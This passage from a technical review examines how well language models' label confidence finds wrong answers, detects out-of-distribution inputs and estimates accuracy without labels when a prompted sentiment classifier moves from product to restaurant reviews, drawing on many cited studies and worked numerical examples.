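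Whatever its cause, a weak ranking limits how many answers the analyst can use. To make no more errors on AfriMMLU in the African languages than in English, the models could have answered only the 7.6% of questions with the highest confidence. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have let them answer 50.8%.

### Scores that cover more than the label

The studies also disagree because their scores cover different parts of the output. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a tiny Qwen model on company filings to list the people, organisations and places in a sentence, then tested it on financial news and on tweets. The last row of the table is for BERT, an older kind of model, which they trained to give each word one of seven fixed labels.

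| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, tokens of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| BERT, label probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |

For Qwen, the probability of the whole output was the best score on filings but the worst of these three on both kinds of new text. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the model wrote its answers in JSON. Brackets and field names have a probability close to 1 in any text, so they dilute the few tokens that carry information. Alves and Vermeersch saw the same problem even without a shift. Their log-probability score had an AUROC of 0.80 when it covered only the answer and 0.64 when it covered the whole output.

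Reading only the label probabilities avoids this dilution. But BERT's scores also covered only the fixed labels, and their ability to rank errors fell the most. BERT had learned the whole task from about a thousand sentences of filings, so the shift may have affected it more than it would affect a general model with a prompt. Even so, BERT's result shows that a score can rank errors almost perfectly on source data and do little better than chance on the target data.

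### The missing experiment

Of these studies, Grimbly's is the closest to testing a prompted classifier on new data. It uses label confidence and keeps the model, instructions and labels fixed while changing the inputs. But translating into a language with little training text is a much bigger change than going from product reviews to restaurant reviews. The exam questions in Huang and colleagues' study also have fixed answers, but the researchers changed the options. Campos and colleagues' verdicts on programs are binary classifications, but judging a program is much harder than judging a review.

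None of these studies first chooses a prompt on labelled source data and then measures how well its label confidence finds errors on a target. Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison of transferred and native prompts could be extended to do this:

1. Optimise one prompt on Flipkart and another on Yelp, with the same three labels in both, so that a missing "neutral" can't cause errors.
2. Classify the same held-out Yelp reviews with each prompt and record the label confidences.
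3. Compute the AUROC of each prompt's confidence for its own right and wrong answers.
4. Repeat this for several searches and several pairs of datasets.

Both prompts would be run on the same reviews, so a lower AUROC for the Flipkart prompt couldn't be due to Yelp reviews being harder. It would suggest that confidence is less useful for finding wrong answers when the prompt comes from other data. If the two AUROCs were equal, any drop in AUROC from Flipkart to Yelp would more likely come from differences between the reviews.

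The test sets would have to be larger than in 2023. If the classifier gets 20% of the labels wrong and the true AUROC is 0.75, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.044 with 150 reviews and 0.017 with 1,000. If an analyst labels 50 Yelp reviews and finds ten errors, the standard error would be about 0.08. Fifty reviews are just enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.75 from chance, but far too few to show whether the AUROC is lower than on Flipkart.

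## Using confidence to recognise inputs of a new kind

A score that is useful for finding wrong answers may be useless for telling where an input came from. Researchers test the latter by calculating an AUROC for how well the score separates source inputs from target inputs, regardless of whether the labels are right.

### The maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score for this purpose. A trained classifier computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities, and the score is the largest of them:

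p(y) = exp f_y / Σ exp f_i

score = max p(y)

For one-token labels, this is the same calculation as label confidence. An input counts as new if its score falls below a threshold.

One of their tests resembles the move from Flipkart to Yelp. They trained a small sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews, then mixed in product reviews. The score separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, higher than the 0.82 it achieved in separating right from wrong answers on IMDB. It did worse when the new texts were more like the training texts. For a program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but 0.61 for blogs.

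Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting new inputs as separate problems. They also warned against taking the probabilities literally. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from real digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually got higher confidence. But a rule that rejected every input with confidence below 80% would have accepted most of the noise.

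The IMDB classifier was trained only on film reviews, so some of the vocabulary in product reviews was new to it. An LLM's training data includes both kinds of review, and later results with pretrained models are much less encouraging.

### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. If one review has logits of 12 and 10 for two labels, and another has 5 and 3, both have a confidence of 0.88. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

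E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(f_i / T)

T is the temperature, set to 1 here. Lower energy should mean a more familiar input. The two reviews have energies of −12.1 and −5.1, so the second looks less familiar even though its confidence is the same. In a real example with images, a familiar picture had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a new one had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

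The score should work because training raises the logit of the correct label on the training data, which lowers the energy. Confidence reflects only part of this effect, because its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two differences partly cancel.

One test of an image classifier used six sets of new images and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Using energy as the score reduced the average share of new images accepted from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

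The argument for energy is weaker for a prompted LLM because it was not trained to label the source data. Calculating energy also requires the raw logits, but a service that returns log-probabilities has already normalised the logits over the whole vocabulary. If the analyst puts the log-probabilities of one-token labels into the formula instead, she gets the negative logarithm of the label mass, which adds no information beyond the label mass itself.

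### Changes of subject and changes of class

Whether confidence falls on new text depends on what has changed. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic ones, which help to decide the label, and background ones, which don't. In a review, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic, while "movie" and "book" are background. If the two kinds are independent and the background is the same for every label, it drops out of the label's probability:

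p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic | y) · p · p(y) ∝ p(semantic | y) · p(y)

An ideal classifier's confidence therefore can't respond to a change in the background alone.

They tested this with RoBERTa, an older model of the same type as BERT, after fine-tuning it on each source dataset. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the source texts and measured the probability it assigned to each new text. The table shows some of their results. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

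| Source | New inputs | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, text probability | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | 36 other topics | 0.789 | 0.602 | no correct label |
| Encyclopedia, 4 classes | 10 other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 | no correct label |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp | 0.671 | 0.779 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.859 | 0.989 | −9.3 |
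| MNLI | SNLI | 0.561 | 0.757 | −4.4 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.756 | 0.967 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.451 | 0.812 | +6.9 |

Confidence was better at detecting new classes, and text probability was better at detecting new subjects and styles in all but one of the 12 pairs.

The last column helps to explain the low scores. Accuracy fell by more than six points in five of those 12 pairs, and the AUROC of confidence was at least 0.75 in each of the five. In the other seven, the AUROC was at most 0.67. When the classifier labelled the new texts well, it was also confident about them, so its confidence was of little use for distinguishing them from the old ones. That is a failure if an analyst wants to know whether a review comes from Yelp, but it is what she would want if she only cares whether the labels are right.

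### Large language models with and without fine-tuning

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In the "far" tests, the new inputs came from other tasks, so a classifier of film reviews might receive "Who was the first American in space?" The "near" tests used customers' requests about banking or travel, with half of the request types as source classes and the other half as new.

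They read the probability of the first token of each label, before and after fine-tuning on the source data. They also tried a score that does not use the labels, which is the cosine distance between the hidden state at the last token of the input and the hidden states of source examples. Cosine distance is based on the angle between two lists of numbers.

| Source | New inputs | Confidence, not fine-tuned (7B–65B) | Confidence, fine-tuned 7B | Cosine distance, not fine-tuned (7B–65B) |
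|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | other tasks | 0.776–0.939 | 0.947 | 0.990–0.991 |
| Newsgroup posts | other tasks | 0.441–0.622 | 0.959 | 0.993–0.999 |
| Banking requests | other banking requests | 0.720–0.823 | 0.936 | 0.891–0.956 |
| Travel requests | other travel requests | 0.584–0.739 | 0.942 | 0.887–0.976 |

Without fine-tuning, confidence was unreliable even when the new inputs belonged to a different task. The largest of the four models did best in both near tests but worst with film reviews as the source. The energy score did not fix the problem. Its AUROC for the 7B model on film reviews was 0.368, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

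Fine-tuning on all the source data raised every score for the 7B model above 0.93, but fine-tuning on only ten film reviews per class lowered the AUROC of confidence from 0.905 to 0.771. Training on a few dozen labels may therefore not make confidence a better detector.

The results without fine-tuning may understate what a good prompt can do. The study's template marks where the input ends and the output begins, but it doesn't state the task or list the labels. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* found that prompts with instructions or labelled examples consistently raised the probability of the labels. Such prompts might also better separate familiar inputs from new ones, but that paper did not test this.

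In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev and two similar current systems, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When none of the options was correct, Jev and Liquid d1 still answered every time, with average confidences between 0.49 and 0.87. Most of the study's lists had ten options, so an even split would have given each option 0.10. These averages show that confidence needn't be low when the correct label is missing, but they don't show how well a threshold would separate such cases from ordinary ones.

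Cosine distance worked much better, and it needs only an open-weight model and some source inputs, which don't have to be labelled. *AP-OOD* (2026) also uses the model's internal representations of tokens, instead of its output probabilities, to detect new inputs in summarisation and translation. An analyst who needs to know whether reviews are of a new kind should try a method like this before label confidence.

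### Why a confident answer doesn't mean a familiar input

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a better formula for confidence won't solve the problem of recognising new kinds of input, because all such scores measure uncertainty about the label. They tested familiar inputs that are ambiguous and new inputs that look clear to the classifier.

Some photographs in a classifier's own dataset show several objects, each with its own label. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In tests of 14 image models, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the new ones.

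Ambiguity doesn't always lower an LLM's confidence either. In Munot's lists with two or more correct options, the most probable correct option was on average 55 to 74 percentage points ahead of the least probable correct one. So a review that fits two labels equally well could still get high confidence for one of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues ran a test on text with BART, an older language model, trained on MNLI to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of MNLI examples correctly. They also gave it examples from SNLI, which has the same three labels but takes its sentences from image captions, and from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

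The table shows the share of new inputs accepted as familiar at a threshold that accepts 95% of MNLI examples. A score that couldn't distinguish new inputs from MNLI examples would accept 95% of the new inputs too.

| Score | SNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Largest logit | 0.950 | 0.884 |
| Entropy (how evenly probability is spread over labels) | 0.957 | 0.827 |
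| Energy | 0.950 | 0.883 |

All four scores were at chance on SNLI and slightly better on QNLI. For QNLI, the study's main text gives a worse figure, above 0.92, than its table does.

The two failures have very different consequences. SNLI uses the same task BART was trained on, so failing to flag an SNLI example does no harm if BART answers it correctly. The study doesn't report BART's accuracy on SNLI, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4.4 points when Arora and colleagues moved it from MNLI to SNLI. If BART behaved similarly, flagging every SNLI example would have rejected many correct answers to catch a few extra errors.

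QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, so a confident answer is useless if the model is doing a different task. For example, "The war ended in 1945" answers "When did the war end?", but the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" don't show whether it does. Every such input should be flagged, but most passed the confidence check.

An analyst will rarely give a sentiment prompt a set of trivia questions by mistake. She should worry more about inputs where the task looks the same but the labels no longer fit, such as neutral Yelp reviews when her prompt allows only "positive" and "negative".

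### Whether it matters if confidence misses a shift

One reply to Li, Lu and colleagues is that most users want to avoid wrong answers and don't care about an input's origin for its own sake. For them, a detector that flags confusing restaurant reviews but not correctly labelled ones is more useful than one that flags every restaurant review. The results of Arora and colleagues support this reply, because confidence separated the datasets best where accuracy had fallen most.

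OOD detection methods can also find errors directly. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next token as a classification and adapts OOD scores to it. The adapted scores were good at detecting false statements in reasoning tasks, and they needed only a single response and no extra training.

Li, Lu and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that people often want a model to handle mild changes well instead of flagging them, and that good design keeps such changes from affecting its predictions much. In one of their experiments, training an image classifier to be uncertain about unusual pictures reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones.

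The reply works for new subjects and styles, but not for new classes. If the correct label isn't on the list, every answer is wrong, and the model may choose one with high confidence. Even for new subjects, a high AUROC for separating Flipkart reviews from Yelp reviews by confidence wouldn't prove that confidence can find the errors on Yelp. The model might be less confident on every Yelp review than on any Flipkart review, while its confidence within Yelp is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Checking for this requires labelled Yelp reviews.

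### The probability of the text itself

Label confidence measures how strongly the model prefers one answer after reading a review. A language model can also measure how probable the review is. Take a review x with tokens x₁ to x_n. The log-probability of the whole text is

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

"The soup was cold" may be an unusual sentence for a model trained on product reviews, though it is obviously negative. This is why GPT-2's text probabilities separated SST-2 from Yelp with an AUROC of 0.987, while confidence had an AUROC of 0.575.

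As with labels of several tokens, this sum favours short texts over long ones. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used long newsgroup posts as the source and short sentences from film reviews as the new inputs. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.008, which means the score separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction.

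Arora and colleagues avoided this with length normalisation. Repetition then raises the average log-probability, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared. They tested sentence pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. The AUROC was 0.196, so these pairs usually looked more familiar than normal ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that recognising a new input requires knowing how probable it is among new inputs as well as among source inputs. Suppose source inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and new inputs are numbers scattered around 2. A perfect model of the source data assigns −2 and +2 the same low probability, even though +2 is probably a new input and −2 is almost certainly an unusual source input.

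### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio makes this comparison. Zhang and colleagues take a pretrained base model and a copy fine-tuned on the source texts, and calculate

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The base model stands in for human language in general. Fine-tuning should make texts like the source data more probable, so a low ratio suggests a familiar text and a high ratio a new one. The following made-up log-probabilities show how the ratio deals with length:

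| Review | Base model | Fine-tuned on Flipkart | log S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Flipkart review | −200 | −180 | −20 |
| Short Flipkart review | −15 | −12 | −3 |
| Short Yelp review | −14 | −16 | +2 |

The fine-tuned model alone assigns the Yelp review a far higher probability than the long Flipkart review. The ratio is lower for both Flipkart reviews than for the Yelp review, because fine-tuning raised the probabilities of the Flipkart reviews and lowered that of the Yelp review.

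In the test where the AUROC had been 0.008, the ratio raised it to 1.000. When the new inputs were requests of unfamiliar types, the ratio's AUROC was 0.994 and 0.993 on two datasets. On a third, with 150 request types, it was 0.917, compared with 0.982 for a method that also used the source labels.

The ratio can fail when the new texts don't resemble ordinary language. Without any spam for training, it detected spam emails in one collection with an AUROC of 0.991. For spam text messages, its AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the raw text probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spammers' deliberate misspellings make the base model a poor guide to their messages.

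Short inputs can also be a problem. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.130 when the new inputs were short yes/no questions on general topics. Calculating the ratio from the model's written answer raised the AUROC to 0.614. A classifier's one-word answer is probably too short for this to help.

An analyst who has only written a prompt doesn't have such a pair of models. The weights are the same with every prompt, and her instruction to label a review doesn't teach the model which words are common on Flipkart. Getting the label's probability twice from the same model wouldn't help either, because the ratio is calculated from the probability of the review's own tokens.

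In *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023) offer a compromise between prompting and fine-tuning. They leave the model unchanged and train a prefix, a set of vectors that the model processes before the text, to make source texts more probable. They then compare each text's probability with and without the prefix. Using GPT-2, with IMDB as the source and Yelp as the new data, they got an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.765 for the energy score of a fine-tuned BERT classifier.

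This method needs source texts but no labels. The IMDB prefix was trained on 25,000 reviews, and an analyst with a few dozen labelled Flipkart reviews may be able to collect thousands of unlabelled ones. She could also skip the training and compare each review's probability with and without some Flipkart reviews placed before it, though none of these studies tests that version.

Even a near-perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs may reject data that the classifier labels accurately. In the tests by Arora and colleagues, using the prefix method to reject unfamiliar reviews would have removed nearly all the Yelp reviews, although RoBERTa's accuracy was 95.4% on Yelp and 95.5% on IMDB.

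### Adding a "none of these" label

If the right label may be missing from the list, the simplest response is to add a "none of these" label and explain when to use it. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) does this for requests in conversations by defining an out-of-scope label alongside the ordinary ones.

The extra label tests only whether the listed labels fit. A restaurant complaint is still negative, so the model should answer "negative" and not the extra label, even though restaurants are a new topic. The extra label therefore suits the analyst's needs better than a detector that flags all Yelp reviews.

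Classifiers trained from scratch have trouble with an "anything else" label because they must learn it from examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model correctly put bottles and cans in the third group, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), Abbas, Azmat and colleagues had an LLM write substitutes for the missing examples. This greatly reduced false positives in tests that included sentiment and toxicity classification, but it still depends on how well the generated texts match those that arrive later.

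A prompted LLM can get the meaning of "none of these" from the words alone, but it does not always apply it correctly. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) asked an LLM to choose a category or answer "none" on four test sets, each with half familiar and half new inputs. The LLM correctly identified whether an input was familiar or new for 72% to 84% of the inputs.

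Such accuracy may be less useful when new inputs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews fit no label, and the model answers "none" for 80% of them and for 10% of the other 950. It will answer "none" correctly for 40 reviews and wrongly for 95, so only about 30% of its "none" answers will be correct.

Models also tend to choose a listed answer when they should reject them all. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 LLMs on MMLU exam questions in which "None of the above" replaced the correct option. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase had little effect, so the models had no general difficulty with the wording.

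Confidence hardly changed when the correct option was "None of the above". GPT-4o-mini's probability for its chosen option fell by only 0.03 on average. The models had reasoned before answering, which can push this probability towards 1 whatever the answer, so the drop might be larger for a model that answers directly.

Accuracy dropped much less in mathematics than in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then find that it isn't listed, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. Judging sentiment is more like business ethics, so a model may well force a lukewarm review into "positive" or "negative". Stronger models have since been released and may be better at rejecting every option.

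*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that LLMs became worse at detecting out-of-scope requests when the label list was longer or each label covered more kinds of request. As the list grew, this ability declined faster than accuracy on in-scope requests. Sentiment lists are short, but "positive" and "negative" are so broad that a model can fit almost any opinion under one of them.

The prompt's wording can make a model more or less likely to reject an input as new. Llama 3 8B was right 32.3% of the time when Tam and colleagues called the correct option "None of the above", and 13.4% when they called it "Answer not found". The prompt in *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) tells the model to treat an input as new whenever it is unsure that a category fits. This should catch more new inputs, but also reject more of the familiar inputs that are difficult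 to classify.

Training involves the same trade-off. When Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "None of the above" option, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong.

The analyst can learn more from the extra label by reading its probability instead of only checking whether the model chose it. A review with 0.55 for "negative" and 0.40 for "none of these" may be worth checking, even though the model's answer is "negative". If she has an open-weight model, a classifier trained on its hidden states may work even better. *ELOQ* (2024) found that such classifiers consistently beat asking the model directly when the task was to detect questions that a given document can't answer.

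She can also test the label before she has any Yelp reviews. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) creates out-of-scope training examples by pairing an ordinary request with a list of labels that leaves out the correct one. The same trick works as a test:

1. Add "none of these" to the prompt and check that accuracy on the labelled Flipkart reviews hasn't fallen.
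2. Remove "negative" from the list and run the prompt on the negative reviews.
3. Count how often the model chooses "none of these" instead of one of the remaining labels.

This is an easy version of the task, because a furious complaint is clearly not positive. If the model still assigns many complaints to the remaining labels, it is unlikely to reject those labels for a lukewarm Yelp review.

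## Using average confidence to estimate accuracy without labels

Before the analyst uses her prompt on thousands of Yelp reviews, she wants to estimate what share of them it will label correctly. She doesn't need to know which reviews the model gets wrong or which look unfamiliar. A confidence score that ranks individual answers badly may still provide this estimate when averaged over the batch, because overconfidence on some reviews can cancel underconfidence on others.

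Most research on this problem is about image classifiers trained on the source data. The methods need only label probabilities, so they can also be used with a prompted LLM, but few studies have tested how accurate they are for LLMs.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the target data:

estimated accuracy = average target confidence

If the model is perfectly calibrated on the target data, its average confidence is an exact estimate of its accuracy. But instruction-trained models are usually overconfident, which makes the estimate too high.

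Kong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.012 on MMLU's exam questions for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.286 for the instruction-trained version. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was within about one percentage point of accuracy for the base version, but could have been off by as much as 29 points for the instruction-trained one.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct for overconfidence by assuming that it is the same on source and target. Their estimator, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy:

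estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which doesn't treat confidence as a probability at all. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source data and measure its accuracy.
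2. Find the threshold at which the share of source inputs with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Use the share of target inputs above the same threshold as the estimate.

If the prompt labels 170 of 200 Flipkart reviews correctly, the threshold lies between the 30th and 31st lowest confidences. Only the order of the confidences matters, so with two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the estimate. Many tied scores are a problem because no threshold can divide them. On film reviews, for example, Qwen3-32B stated a confidence of exactly 95% for more than half its answers.

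Suppose a prompt has an accuracy of 0.85 and an average confidence of 0.90 on Flipkart. On Yelp, its average confidence is 0.84, and 78% of reviews are above the threshold.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.85 − (0.90 − 0.84) | 0.79 |
| Average thresholded confidence | share above the threshold | 0.78 |

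Average confidence suggests that accuracy has hardly changed, because it does not correct for the five points of overconfidence the model already had on Flipkart. The other two estimators suggest a fall of six or seven points. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since both use the same confidences and source labels.

The small number of source labels also limits the precision of both estimates for Yelp. With 36 labelled reviews, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of about six points, as large as the fall in this example. If the analyst measures source accuracy on the reviews she used to choose the prompt, the result will tend to be too high, and so will both estimates. She can avoid this by measuring accuracy on Flipkart reviews that she didn't use to write or choose the prompt.

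### Results for trained classifiers

Guillory and colleagues tested their method on 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new data were six sets of images, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Estimates that assumed accuracy hadn't changed were off by an average of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, and using difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2.

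They got it down to 5.0 points by also learning how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. They learned this from labelled photographs that they had blurred or otherwise damaged. An analyst could try something similar by adding typos to her labelled Flipkart reviews, but restaurant reviews may not affect the prompt the way typos do.

The tests by Garg and colleagues include two text datasets, Amazon reviews and online comments, which they classified with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives each estimator's average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data. Living-17 contains animal photographs in 17 broad classes. In the last Living-17 row, the new photographs show animals from the same 17 classes, but of kinds that were missing from the training data.

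| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Living-17, same kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

The threshold method did best in every row. Average confidence depended heavily on temperature scaling. Without scaling, its error on the Amazon reviews was 8.0 points. Difference of confidences needed no scaling on those reviews because the subtraction had already removed most of the overconfidence.

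The small errors on Amazon reviews are encouraging for sentiment analysis, but hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out the simplest estimate, that accuracy stays the same. If accuracy on the new reviews was within two points of the source accuracy, that estimate would have done just as well.

The last row may be closest to the analyst's problem, because restaurant reviews are a new kind of input with the same labels. Even the best estimator in that row was off by 14.5 points on average. Her estimates may well be off by less, because an LLM has probably read many restaurant reviews, whereas these networks had never seen the new kinds of animals in training.

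### Errors made with high confidence

All three estimates can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the analyst's prompt allows only "positive" and "negative", and 30% of the Yelp reviews are neutral. The model misclassifies all of these with a confidence of 0.97, which is above the threshold. On the other 70%, it behaves exactly as it did on Flipkart.

| | Flipkart | Yelp | Calculation for Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
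| True accuracy | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 + (0.92 − 0.90) |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1 |

Accuracy has fallen by 25 points, but every estimate of it has risen slightly. The confidence of 0.97 is made up, but in tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was also almost as confident as usual when the correct option was "None of the above".

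The threshold method is vulnerable to such errors for a simple reason. It counts every answer above the threshold as right and every answer below it as wrong, so

estimate − true accuracy = share of wrong answers above the threshold − share of right answers below it

The method sets the threshold so that, on the source data, the share of wrong answers above it equals the share of right answers below it. Of 100 Flipkart reviews, the 15 below the threshold might include nine wrong answers and six right ones, with another six wrong answers above it. The estimate for Yelp is correct only if the two shares are still equal there. The neutral reviews add 30 percentage points of wrong answers above the threshold and no right answers below it, so the estimate is 30 points too high.

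Garg and colleagues examined this balance in a simple model of a classifier with two cues, one that always points to the right label and one that usually does. If the unreliable cue is wrong more often in the target data, confident errors and low-confidence correct answers increase together, and the estimate stays correct. But if the reliable cue is never as strong in the target data as it sometimes was in the source data, the two can become unequal, and the method then overestimates accuracy.

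Confidence-based estimates can be just as misleading on real data. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that researchers selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. On this set, average confidence was off by 47.6 points in Guillory and colleagues' tests, and difference of confidences was about as bad. Learning from damaged photographs reduced the error only to 38.9 points.

Most published tests also exclude cases like the analyst's neutral reviews, where no label fits. Guillory and colleagues, for example, used only images whose class appeared in both datasets, so the classifier always had the right label available. The analyst should check that her labels cover the Yelp reviews before she relies on any of these estimators.

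### A change in the label mix

Average confidence can also change when only the mix of reviews changes. Suppose the model has an average confidence of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0.75 on negative ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the average is 0.85. If only 20% of the reviews are positive, it falls to 0.79.

This fall may or may not reflect a change in accuracy, depending on how accurate the prompt is on each class:

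| Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews | Accuracy, 50/50 mix | Accuracy, 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Difference of confidences gives an accuracy estimate of 0.79 in all three rows. The estimate is right in the top row, where confidence matches accuracy for each class. In the middle row it is a false alarm, and in the bottom row accuracy has gone up. If the analyst has enough labelled Flipkart reviews, she can check which row applies by comparing confidence with accuracy for each class on those reviews.

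The threshold method has the same weakness. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied it in image classifiers, where a threshold is used to flag new kinds of input. They set one threshold to flag 5% of familiar images, then simulated many changes in the label mix. The more the mix changed, the more the flagged share could differ from 5%, because typical scores differed between classes. They solve this with a separate threshold for each predicted class.

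Classifiers trained on classes of unequal size tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single temperature can make average confidence match overall accuracy while increasing the mismatch between classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits separate parameters for each class, in temperature scaling and two other estimators, and combines several confidence scores. This reduced the error in estimated accuracy by 43% on real-world image classification.

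Corrections for each class are still limited. Without the true labels, an analyst can only apply them by predicted label, and the share of correct answers for a predicted label can change with the mix of classes. In the hospital study by Goodman and colleagues, a correction fitted to "yes" answers in the first health system would have greatly overestimated their accuracy in the second, where true cases were rarer.

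### Why no estimator works for every shift

A better formula can't solve these problems in general, because the same unlabelled reviews can fit different accuracies. Suppose reviews differ only in tone, and the model labels every warm review "positive" and every cool one "negative". Half of the source reviews are positive, and 90% of those are warm. Some customers complain politely, so 40% of the negative reviews are warm too. The model is therefore right on 90% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones, which makes its accuracy 75%.

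On the source, 65% of reviews are warm. On the target, only 50% are. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **The label mix has changed.** Happy and unhappy customers write as before, but there are more unhappy ones. Only 20% of reviews are now positive, and accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
- **The inputs have changed.** Cool reviews have become more common, but a review of a given tone is as likely to be positive as before. On the source, 69% of warm reviews were positive and 86% of cool ones were negative. Accuracy is now 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 86%, or about 77%.

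Accuracy has fallen by nine points in one case and risen by two in the other, but the target reviews and the model's log-probabilities look exactly the same in both. The analyst therefore can't use them to calculate which explanation is right.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the source data and the target inputs, you can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if your assumptions fix the probability of each label for each target input. Every estimator therefore depends on some assumption about the shift, and none can be right for all shifts. Afrin and Shihab's proof that no correction can guarantee calibration without target labels has a similar basis.

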